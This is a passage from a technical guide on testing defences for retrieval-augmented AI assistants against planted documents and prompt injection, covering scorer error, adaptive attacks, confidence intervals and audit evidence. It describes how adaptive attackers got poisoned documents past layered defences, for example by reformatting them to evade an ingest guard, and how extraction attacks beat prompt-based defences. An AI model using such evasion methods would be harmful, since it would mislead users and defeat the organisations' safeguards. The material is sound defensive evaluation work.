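| Scorer | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | 60 positive | 60 positive |
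| Model judge | 35 positive, 9 uncertain | 11 positive, 10 uncertain |

By the judge's count, TrustRAG reduced the number of successful attacks by more than two thirds, from 35 to 11. Another 9 answers without the defence and 10 with it were uncertain. Even if all 10 were successes and none of the 9 were, the number would still have fallen from 35 to 21.

The scorer also changed which defence looked better. KeywordAgg is a defence that has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. On Natural Questions, string matching counted 42 positives for KeywordAgg and 46 for TrustRAG, while the judge counted 20 for KeywordAgg and 7 for TrustRAG.

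The researchers then read all 40 pairs of HotpotQA answers whose string-matching label had changed under TrustRAG. They confirmed 16 of the 20 failures that TrustRAG appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 it appeared to introduce. In the other 14, the answer given with TrustRAG mentioned the attacker's target but questioned or rejected the evidence for it.

The hand audit gave a net gain of 10, while the judge's totals imply 24. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the audit left out answers whose label hadn't changed, including those to 40 questions that string matching counted as positive both with and without the defence. Some of those answers probably went from endorsing the false claim to rejecting it, a change only the judge could detect.

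### How far to trust a model judge

Dahal and Xiong also compared the judge's labels on 100 outputs with those of people who didn't know which condition each output came from. Five outputs had no attacker's target. Of the other 95, the judge was uncertain about 26 and agreed with the people on 64 of the remaining 69. The paper reports overall agreement of 69 out of 100, counting the uncertain labels as disagreements and the five outputs without a target as agreements. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement on typical answers may well be higher. The judge was less reliable on whether an answer was correct, agreeing with people on 50 of the 68 outputs it labelled yes or no.

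*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic. It compared four model judges with human labels on the output of jailbroken models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did on average only slightly better than chance. People had labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the set left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result therefore suggests that judges are weakest on the answers that matter most to an attack success rate, not that half of all their labels are wrong. It also concerns jailbreaks rather than planted documents. Adding more judges may not help much, since on some kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

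A scorer's mistakes would matter less if they affected every run equally. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when they don't. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the scorer detects a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, then the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

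In one example, attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the scorer is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates can still be 60% and 46% if the scorer makes different errors on the two systems. For the first, it detects 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes. For the second, it detects 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures. If these systems were the company's assistant with its filter off and on, the tester would report a fall of 14 percentage points in the attack success rate, although the true rate had not changed.

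Defences often change how a model writes, so a scoring rule can make more errors on one defence than on another. TrustRAG's median answer to harmless questions was about 170 words long. A long answer has more room to mention a false claim and reject it, which may be why string matching overstated attack success against TrustRAG so much.

The tester should therefore label a random sample of answers by hand from each of the four conditions and calculate the scorer's errors separately for each. The sample must include answers that the scorer called negative, or it can't reveal missed successes. Once the tester knows both error rates, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

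$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Both systems in the example then come out at the correct figure of 50%. The correction works badly when the share of successes the judge detects is close to the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, because a small error in either estimate then changes the result a great deal. If those shares are 55% and 45%, for example, it is better to use a different judge than to correct the results.

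String matching is still the right way to score some tests. For example, a marker string from a restricted memo should never appear in an answer to a warehouse employee, whatever the answer says about it. String matching is less reliable for planted instructions, because the assistant might quote a marker while refusing to obey the instruction that contains it. A request to the tester's server is clearer evidence that the assistant obeyed.

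Scoring errors can also come from how answers are saved. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of each final answer from KeywordAgg. String matching then found 23 positives out of 100 on HotpotQA, which looked like a large improvement on the 60 found without a defence. With the complete answers, the count was also 60. The researchers could correct the error without running the model again because they had kept the raw outputs.

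### Removing passages from the context

When the model gives the attacker's answer, a planted passage in the prompt is not necessarily the cause. Of the 60 positives on HotpotQA with the defence off, 14 were already positive on clean retrieval, so the attack can have caused at most the other 46.

To check those, Dahal and Xiong removed the planted passage, left the others in their original order and had the model answer again. The attacker's answer disappeared in 45 of the 46 cases. They also gave the model a planted passage with no others, and it produced the attacker's answer for 57 of the 60 questions.

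Removing a planted passage can leave the model with fewer genuine passages than retrieval from a clean corpus would have, because the planted passage may have pushed a genuine one out of the top five and removal doesn't put it back. In this experiment, 22 of the 100 contexts had none of the passages that supported the correct answer, and the attack succeeded on 19 of those questions. It succeeded on 10 of the 21 questions for which the retriever had found all the supporting passages. The tester needs the removal test to find out whether an answer depends on the planted text, and the clean run to find out what the user would have read without the attack.

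Removal tests can also detect an attack that relies on genuine documents. The researchers wrote passages intended to produce a false answer only when the model combined them with a particular genuine passage. They gave the model the retrieved context with both passages, with each one alone and with neither. String matching found the false answer for 27 of 311 questions, but only 7 of those answers needed both passages. For 17 of the 27, the planted passage was enough by itself.

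The retriever had returned both passages for only 149 of the 311 questions, so the attack could not work as intended on the other 162. A tester who saw only the 7 successes might credit the model with resisting combinations that it had often not received.

### Taking the retriever out of the test

The tester can also leave out the retriever and choose the documents the model receives. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) does this to study whether retrieval makes models more willing to answer harmful questions, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. A poor retriever might miss a dangerous document and make the model look safer than it is.

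The benchmark measures harmful answers, not attacks on the corpus. The user asks for something dangerous, and the documents are ordinary Wikipedia articles that nobody has tampered with. The researchers asked five models 346 harmful questions under four document conditions. These are the shares of questions for which two of the models gave the specific harmful information requested:

| Documents supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
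|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| A document that contains the answer | 41.3% | 82.9% |
| Documents on the subject, without the answer | 4.3% | 17.3% |
| Unrelated documents | 0.3% | 2.3% |

The percentages measure how often the answer matched the expected harmful one. The researchers also had three models judge whether each answer was harmful. The rates from these judgments were lower, partly because the models often did not flag descriptions of historical events. The models agreed with each other only moderately, but their judgments mostly showed the same differences between conditions.

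The low rates with unrelated documents don't show that such documents make a model safer. Many of the refusals in that condition were only statements that the documents didn't contain the answer. The researchers also changed the instructions, telling the model to use its own knowledge when it had no documents and only the supplied documents when it had them. A tester who uses this design should also run the no-document condition with the documents-only instruction, to separate the effect of the documents from that of the wording.

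An and colleagues had found a larger effect from harmless documents. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it, and the rate was still 7.9% when the retrieved documents were safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested documents that were on topic but lacked the answer, and found a clear rise in harmful answers only for Qwen. Qwen sometimes described the documents as unhelpful and then answered from its training. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so they don't establish how common the effect is. In both, a model's safety score without retrieval was a poor guide to its behaviour in a RAG system.

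The invented company could adapt the four conditions to planted pages. The tester would ask the model each severance question separately with no documents, with the planted page, with genuine pages about severance, and with pages about the car park. If the model repeats the false terms only when it receives the planted page, the page is almost certainly the cause. Because this test skips ingestion and retrieval, the result applies only to prompt assembly and the model.

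### Measuring ordinary usefulness

As in leakage tests, an assistant can pass an attack test by refusing every question. Gemma-7B showed a milder form of this problem in An and colleagues' study. It looked relatively safe, but when answering from documents it was right only 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2% of the questions. A model that has trouble finding correct answers in documents may also miss dangerous ones.

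*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, therefore reports both the attack success rate and how well the model does the user's task. When the company's tester runs the 100 harmless questions, once with the filter off and once with it on, the results should list correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

The tester should compare the system's answers with known correct ones, not only with another system's. Jia and colleagues criticise studies that call a defence harmless because the defended model does about as well as an undefended one, since both may be poor. They measured performance directly and found that two training-based defences, StruQ and SecAlign, made the models substantially worse at general tasks.

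The main drawback of a detector is false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate affects many questions, because the retriever returns several chunks for each one. If the company's filter wrongly removes 1% of genuine chunks and its errors are independent, the chance that a question loses at least one of its five chunks is $1-0.99^5$, or about 5%. Jia and colleagues found detectors with a high AUC that still raised many false alarms or missed many attacks. This can happen because AUC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs, while a filter in use also needs a fixed threshold.

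Usefulness can be harder to score than attacks. In Dahal and Xiong's test on 200 harmless HotpotQA questions, the judge marked 87 answers as correct without a defence. With TrustRAG, it marked 20 of those 87 as still correct and 5 as incorrect, and couldn't decide about the other 62. TrustRAG could therefore have made the system lose anywhere from 5 to 67 of its 87 correct answers, and the researchers rightly call the question unresolved. Before the company adopted such a defence, somebody would have to read the undecided answers, which might take only an afternoon.

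The tester should also measure usefulness while planted pages are in the index. If the filter makes the assistant refuse whenever it detects a planted page, nobody reads the false severance terms, but one employee with a wiki account can stop the assistant from answering any question about severance.

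## Adaptive attackers and statistical uncertainty

In the comparisons described so far, the tester switches the defence on and off but keeps the attack the same, whereas a real attacker can change it. For example, an employee who plants a false severance page and sees that the assistant ignores it can rewrite the page and wait for the next ingestion.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of attacker. A static attacker writes the planted text in advance and never queries the target. An adaptive attacker watches how the defended system behaves and revises the text. Public benchmarks mostly contain static attacks, because benchmark developers chose the texts before the defence existed. Static attacks take few resources to run and are good for finding a control that has stopped working, but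 a low success rate shows only that the defence works against those particular texts.

### One defence and two attacks

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested a defence of their own that has three layers:

- The *ingest guard* scores each new document for signs of planted text and blocks it if the score is 0.5 or more.
- The *retrieval scorer* gives each retrieved document a trust score and drops any below 0.35.
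- The *consensus vote* has three models from different companies answer the question, and accepts an answer that at least two of them give.

Layered defenses are attractive because if three layers each missed 20% of planted documents, and the misses were independent, only 0.8% would get past all three.

The researchers used 100 questions from Natural Questions and the five texts per question that PoisonedRAG's authors had published. They then adapted the attack to the ingest guard by changing only the formatting of the documents. They kept the false claims as they were and had no access to the retriever. They also ran both attacks on HotpotQA. These are the average success rates over repeated runs:

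| Attack and dataset | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Published attack, Natural Questions | 79% | 1% |
| Adapted attack, Natural Questions | 56% | 62% |
| Published attack, HotpotQA | 89% | 10% |
| Adapted attack, HotpotQA | 86% | 85% |

On Natural Questions, the formatting change weakened the attack against the undefended system. A tester who compared the 62% with the old baseline of 79% would conclude that TriShieldRAG still gave some protection. To keep conditions matched, testers therefore need to run the undefended system again whenever the attack changes.

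The 1% depended almost entirely on the ingest guard, which blocked planted documents for 99 of the 100 questions. One of the guard's indicators gave every planted document a score of exactly 0.5, just enough to block it. After the formatting change, no document scored above 0.31, and all 500 passed the guard.

Until then, the published attack had barely tested the other two layers, because almost nothing reached them. The researchers could probably have discovered this without adapting the attack, by switching off the ingest guard and running the published attack again. Testers should switch off each layer of a defence in turn and rerun the attack.

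### Why the layers failed together

The retrieval scorer adds up three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{trust} = 0.45\,s + 0.35\,c + 0.20\,r.$$

Here $s$ is the system's trust in the document's source, $c$ measures how many of the document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents, and $r$ is the retriever's relevance score. Planted documents that all repeat one false claim share many words, so if enough of them are retrieved, they get higher values of $c$ than the genuine documents.

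Mohanty and colleagues expected this reversal once planted documents made up half of the results. They measured it at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. They tried to predict this threshold from the similarity of the documents but failed, so a company would have to measure it on its own corpus. When the system retrieves five documents, two planted ones are enough to cause the reversal on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

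The reversal then undermines the consensus vote. If the models disagree, the system drops the lowest-scoring third of the documents by trust, retrieves again and holds a second vote. After the reversal, the documents it drops are the genuine ones. All three models also read the same documents, so the same false claim can mislead them all.

To measure the effect, the researchers fixed the number of planted documents among the five that reached the retrieval scorer:

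| Planted documents | Attack success | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models' answers agreed most when every document was planted and nearly every answer was wrong. This agreement mainly reflects whether the documents are consistent with each other. Even when there was no attack, the vote led the system to discard a genuine document for 11 of the 100 questions, because the models phrased the same fact differently.

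The experiment gave the defence an unrealistic advantage by labelling the planted documents as poisoned. This lowered their trust scores by 0.18 compared with ordinary documents, and a real system would have no such label. The experiment also put the defence at a disadvantage, because one of the ingest guard's three detectors never ran. The code didn't set it up, and a working version might have caught some of the adapted documents.

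Mohanty and colleagues conclude that defences that judge the retrieved documents as a group do not fail independently. They think answering from each document separately, as KeywordAgg does, is sounder, but they did not test such a design. If the invented company buys a layered defence, its tester should find out what information each layer uses, because two layers that rely on the same retrieved text may offer little more protection than one.

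### How other defences fared

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of adaptive attack: attacks computed from a model's internals, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the kinds that seemed most likely to work. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

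On a selection of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human result came from hundreds of people competing for $20,000 in prizes, so it doesn't show that one person beats one program. It does suggest that a company which relies only on automated tools will miss weaknesses. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker trained on a score may learn to fool the scorer instead of the defence.

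An adaptive attack can also fail because the attack itself is weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each action of an AI agent against rules enforced outside the model. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent had a success rate of 2.6%. The researchers warn that their changes to the attack may have made the agent less likely to obey the planted instruction, regardless of Progent. Running the adapted attack without Progent would have tested this, but they did not do so.

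The choice of test cases can exaggerate the difference between static and adaptive attacks. He et al. compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But they measured the static attacks on 420 cases and, to save computation, the adaptive attacks on a "vulnerable subset" of 40. Some of the difference may therefore come from easier cases. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the effect of adaptation from that of case selection.

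### No leaks in 15,000 attacks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations, ranging from no defence to several defences combined. The target was a chatbot with three secrets in its instructions. An attacking model sent it ten prompts per round, received the replies, and refined the best prompts in the next round.

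Five of the defences relied on instructions to the model or on screening the user's input. All five had suffered a severe leak by round 277. An output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. A combination of the filter with the other defences did equally well. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for both configurations, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.)

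An advantage of the filter is that it runs in ordinary code outside the model, so an attacker who persuades the model to reveal a secret has not changed the filter. When the filter was removed from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though none of the leaks was severe.

However, the zero is weak evidence that no secrets leaked in another form. Both the filter and the program that counted leaks looked for exact text. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the reply would have passed the filter and the program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The result supports the claim that no exact copy of the protected text reached the attacker, which is close to what the filter guarantees by design.

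The result also doesn't transfer easily to a RAG system. Three secrets make a short list, but the invented company's HR folder contains thousands of facts that HR staff may read and warehouse staff may not, and a model normally puts facts into its own words. The tests covered only prompts typed into the chat window, not planted documents. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells such security testing, so independent replication would be valuable.

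### Reporting the attacker's effort

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the report gives the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts, the time spent and the rule for stopping.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker a great deal. Against a defence called MELON, the automated search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details. The report should list what the attacker could read beforehand (source code, documentation, prompt templates) and what the system returned after each attempt. Seeing a detector's score helps an attacker much more than seeing only the final answer.

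The reported number of attempts should include failures during development. In the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, each case had 32 sessions of five tries, so reporting only the success rate would leave out up to 160 attempts per case.

Time means both working hours and computing time. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Ingestion can slow an attack on a RAG system. If the invented company's connector runs once a night, an attacker who revises one wiki page after each run would need about nine months for 277 rounds. That delay gives some protection, but not much against an attacker who plants many versions at once or practises on a private copy of the defence. The tester should work on a copy of the index that ingests changes immediately, and report the production delay separately.

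The tester should choose the stopping rule before starting. Deep and colleagues stopped each long run when the leak score reached 0.9 out of 1, or after 500 rounds. The *sandwich defence*, which puts security rules at both ends of the prompt, scored at most 0.05 in the first 25 rounds but reached 0.95 at round 277. A tester who stopped after 25 rounds would have thought it nearly sound.

A developer who stops testing when the results look good may also owe those results to luck. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. A series of 300 independent attempts has about a 5% chance of containing no successes. If the developer runs ten such series without making the system any more secure in between, the chance that at least one contains no successes is about 40%. A report that presents only that series is misleading, even if every number in it is correct.

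### When no attack succeeds

If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 0 successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

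The company's retrieval test falls short of this. Its 300 runs cover only 60 questions, each run five times. The permission filter should give the same result every time, so the four repeats of each question add almost no information. If the tester counts each question once, the bound is 3/60, or 5%. Repeating questions can reveal intermittent faults, such as a filter that times out under load, but the tester would learn more from 300 different questions.

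The formula doesn't apply to an adaptive search, in which each attempt builds on earlier ones. Deep and colleagues' zero therefore doesn't support a bound of 0.02% (3 divided by 15,000), even for exact copies of the secrets. One solution is to test in two stages. The attacker first adapts the planted pages on a practice set of questions. The tester then freezes the best version and measures it on new questions. The bound or interval from the second stage applies to that frozen attack.

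A small success rate per attempt can be a large risk if the attacker keeps trying, as with the jailbreak that had 392 tries. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. A warehouse employee could ask the assistant 100 questions in an afternoon, so a serious leak is still possible if testing hasn't ruled out a 1% success rate.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so this calculation can be very inaccurate. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The difference is probably because some targets were easy and others resisted nearly every attack, so repeated attempts on the hard ones achieved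 little. Testers should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts rather than calculate the later figures from the first.

### Intervals for small counts

When some attacks succeed, the usual textbook interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly near zero. For 1 success in 100, it runs from about −1% to 3%, and a negative success rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

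$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

This gives 0.2% to 5.4% for 1 success in 100, and 35% to 65% for 20 successes in 40. A test on 40 cases therefore can't distinguish a defence that fails a little over a third of the time from one that fails nearly two thirds of the time.

For TriShieldRAG, Mohanty and colleagues report 62 ± 0.8% with the defence and 56 ± 2.5% without it. The ± values are standard deviations over repeated runs on the same 100 questions, so they don't reflect the choice of questions. For 100 questions, the formula gives Wilson intervals of 52% to 71% with the defence and 46% to 65% without it.

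Both systems answered the same questions, so comparing the results question by question would be more precise than comparing two separate intervals, but the extra six percentage points are still weak evidence that TriShieldRAG makes a system more vulnerable in general. The undefended system also used one model, while TriShieldRAG used three, and the researchers sometimes saw two smaller models outvote Claude when Claude had the right answer. The loss of protection is much clearer, because the attack success rate with the defence on rose from 1% to 62%.

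### Thirty attacks reworded ten times

Suppose the company's tester thinks of 30 different ways to plant false severance terms and has a language model reword each one ten times. The resulting 300 planted pages are not 300 independent trials, because ten versions of one idea mostly test the same thing.

A standard formula for grouped samples estimates how many independent trials the pages are worth. With $g$ groups of $m$ pages and a correlation $\rho$ between the results within a group,

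$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{gm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If rewording makes no difference, $\rho=1$ and the 300 pages count as 30 trials. If $\rho=0.5$, they count as about 55. They count as 300 only if the results for two versions of one idea are no more alike than the results for two unrelated attacks.

When no attack succeeds, the tester can't estimate $\rho$ from the results. A cautious tester would count the 30 ideas as the trials instead of the 300 pages, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 10%. When some attacks succeed, the uncertainty depends on how the successes are spread across ideas. Suppose 30 of the 300 pages work, and these are all ten versions of three ideas. The Wilson interval is 7% to 14% if the pages are treated as independent, but 3% to 26% if the ideas are treated as the trials, with 3 successes in 30.

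Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report with the number AI 800-3, use a more flexible method called a generalised linear mixed model. It separates variation between test items from variation between repeated runs of the same item. They applied it to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks of ordinary ability, not to attacks, but a tester can adapt it. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that wording $j$ of attack idea $i$ succeeds in one run, a simple version is

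$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\mu+a_i+b_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ sets the general level of success, $a_i$ is the extra strength or weakness of an idea, and $b_{ij}$ is the effect of a particular wording. The model estimates how much the $a_i$ and $b_{ij}$ vary. The remaining variation is randomness between runs of the same page, and the tester needs several runs of each page to separate it from the effect of wording.

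NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows why the separation is useful. Language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments. On the table questions, their answers to any one question were more consistent, but their scores varied more between questions. An attack success rate of 10% can likewise come from a few planted pages that work every time or from many that work occasionally. The company might remove the first problem by fixing one fault in the parser, while the second suggests a general weakness in how the model treats retrieved text.

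Mixed models require more assumptions than a simple average and work poorly when very few attacks succeed. In that case, the tester would do better to report the results for each idea in a table and calculate a cautious interval from the number of ideas.

### Which attacks an interval covers

Keller and colleagues distinguish performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because it includes the chance involved in choosing the questions. A reviewer usually wants to know about similar attacks as well as the tested ones, so the tester needs the larger interval. Running the same 30 attacks a thousand times would measure performance on those 30 very precisely but add little information about other attacks.

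Even the larger interval assumes that the tester sampled fairly from some population, but nobody has a list of all the ways to plant a false page, and no sample can include attacks that nobody has yet devised. The report should therefore describe the population that was sampled, such as "PoisonedRAG texts in their published format, five per question, aimed at questions from Natural Questions". For that population, TriShieldRAG's 1 success in 100 gives an interval of 0.2% to 5.4%. The adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time, far outside that interval, because a change of formatting had created documents that the sample did not represent. Testing more questions would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to 62%.

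## The evidence a reviewer needs

Suppose the invented company's security manager has to approve release 4.2 of the assistant. The tester gives her a two-page summary, which reports 300 retrieval runs and no leaks. She didn't watch the tests, and she has to decide whether that figure supports the claim that a staff account can't retrieve HR or legal documents. She needs answers to five questions:

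| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| What did the company claim? | The written claim and pass criterion, dated before the first run |
| What did the tester test? | The manifest, the index snapshot and the coverage table |
| Did the test work? | Runs in which the HR account retrieved the seeded documents, and a sample of scores that people checked |
| Can I check it? | The raw traces, the scoring program and the hashes |
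| Does it still apply? | The manifest of the system now in use, to compare with the tested one |

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows from professional auditing to define what a claim must specify before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so a reviewer cannot check it. The definition suits RAG systems equally well.

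Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. One authenticated exception contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every action and that each one complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Without this third verdict, people tend to count a missing record as a pass.

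### One complete trace

This trace comes from the company's retrieval test, in which the tester asked 60 questions from a staff account, five times each.

| Field | Value in this run | What the reviewer can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and case | Retrieval claim, case R-017; expected result: no HR or legal chunk | That the run bears on this claim and met or failed a criterion set in advance |
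| Versions | Release 4.2; answering model of 3 February; embedding model 2; prompt template 31; permission filter 1.8 | That the result applies to the release awaiting approval |
| Index hash | 7c1e…a94b | That the tester searched the recorded snapshot and not a smaller index |
| Test account | staff-test-2, in the groups "staff" and "northern depots" | That the person asking had no right to read HR documents |
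| Query | "What do we pay people who have to move for a job?" | That the question could have led to a restricted document |
| Retrieved chunks | Five, listed below | That the permission filter worked, whatever the model answered |
| Assembled prompt | Full text, 1,940 words | That the chunks reached the model, in the intended part of the prompt |
| Raw output | "The travel policy covers removal costs up to £1,500." | That the scorer judged the answer the assistant actually gave |
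| Actions | None; no request to the tester's server | That no data left by another route |
| Score | Pass, from scorer version 5 | That a second scorer would agree |
| Repeat and time | Third of five; 12 March, 14:06:31 UTC | That the tester kept every repeat, and made this run after the last change to the system |

These are the five chunks:

| Rank | Source | Similarity | Who may read it, according to the index | Who may read it, according to the source |
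|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Travel policy (wiki) | 0.81 | Staff | Staff |
| 2 | Moving house: common questions (wiki) | 0.78 | Staff | Staff |
| 3 | Transfers and allowances (drive) | 0.77 | Staff | **HR only** |
| 4 | New depots (wiki) | 0.71 | Staff | Staff |
| 5 | How to claim expenses (drive) | 0.69 | Staff | Staff |

The scorer wrongly passed this run. Somebody had moved the third document from an open folder to the HR folder, but the connector had left the old access list on the document's chunks. The scorer missed the leak because it checked the chunks against the access lists in the index instead of those on the drive.

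Under Zhao's rule, this trace contradicts the claim if the tester exported the drive's permissions when taking the snapshot. The other four repeats returned the same chunks, so the correct count is five failures in 300 runs, all from one question. If the trace had omitted the source's permissions, the reviewer could only have called the run undecidable.

The trace should record the version of the embedding model with each similarity score. A score of 0.77 means little without it because, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, changing the embedding model invalidates comparisons with earlier scores. The trace should also include every retrieved chunk, not only those the answer cites. According to *ProvenAI* (2026), a system that cites only genuine passages can still give answers that depend on passages it didn't cite.

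Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, want the log to contain the scorer's input, instructions and decision. They collected faults from published evaluations, including a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a system that searches the web, *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds the retriever's settings and locale, each page's content and whether the page was accessible, since a reviewer who visits the page a month later may find different text.

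### From a policy document to an independent retest

A company can offer many kinds of evidence for the same claim. This table lists them from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The company intended to keep staff out of HR files | Whether the system follows the policy |
| Screenshot | The assistant gave this answer once, if the image is genuine | The version, the account and any attempts that went differently |
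| Summary rate | The tester counted no failures in 300 runs | Whether the test worked and whether the tester counted correctly |
| Raw traces | What the system retrieved and answered in each recorded run | Runs that nobody recorded, and errors in the records |
| Package that the reviewer can rerun | The saved materials produce the reported result | Mistakes built into the package, such as poor questions |
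| Independent retest | A second team with its own questions and accounts got the same result | Attacks that neither team tried |

A policy document is weak evidence of what the system does, but the reviewer still needs it because it defines what counts as a leak. Configuration files are also necessary but weak evidence. In an example of Zhao's, a company claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The configuration includes an approval step, but the reviewer can't tell from it whether a person approved the emails sent in March, because it doesn't record emails.

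Zhao also shows how little a successful rerun can prove. The study tested methods for finding AI agents with more permissions than their tasks need, and a rerun reproduced the saved output exactly. One method had an F1 score of 0.654, but a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601 and did slightly better than the method on two of the six data sources. A buyer would have learned more from the comparison with that rule than from the rerun.

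Only parts of a RAG evaluation will reproduce exactly. The retriever should return the same chunks from the same saved index, and a scoring program should give the same scores to the same answers. The model's answers may differ between runs. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The reviewer should therefore rescore the saved answers first, and treat new answers as a fresh sample.

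The order in the table isn't absolute. A review in which an independent team asked ten questions about last year's release is weaker evidence than 300 full traces from the current release.

### Examining, interviewing and testing

The online notes *800-53a* define the three methods in NIST's guide for assessors, SP 800-53A. Assessors *examine* documents, mechanisms or activities by reviewing and analysing them. They *interview* people, alone or in groups. They *test* a mechanism by running it under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

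The security manager could use all three on the permission filter. She would examine the traces and the exported permissions, and ask the engineer who maintains the connector what happens when a file moves to another folder. Then she would move a file herself and ask the assistant about it. The interview may well be the quickest way to find this fault, because engineers often know which cases their code doesn't handle. She should also ask the tester which runs he discarded, since they may not be recorded in the package.

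SP 800-53A also requires assessors to choose how much to cover. At the basic level, NIST asks for a representative sample. Reviewers should sample only what they can't check in full, because a sample can miss a fault. If the manager reads 30 of the 300 traces at random, she has only about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five that the scorer got wrong. If she reads one trace from each of 30 different questions, the chance rises to 50%. A short script that compares all 1,500 retrieved chunks with the drive's permissions would certainly find the fault.

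A person usually needs to read the answers. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise sampling passes, failures and cases whose results varied between repeats, with extra examples from rare but important categories. When they searched logs for refusals using a list of phrases, they missed many that the models had worded differently.

The reviewer's independence matters most when the evidence is incomplete and someone must decide what to ask for next. A NIST guide for organisations outside the federal government lets the customer set the depth and coverage of an assessment. But an outside firm that reads 20 traces chosen by the developer has little independence in practice. An internal reviewer who picks her own traces and reports to someone other than the head of the project may review the system better.

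### Failed runs, excluded cases and retests

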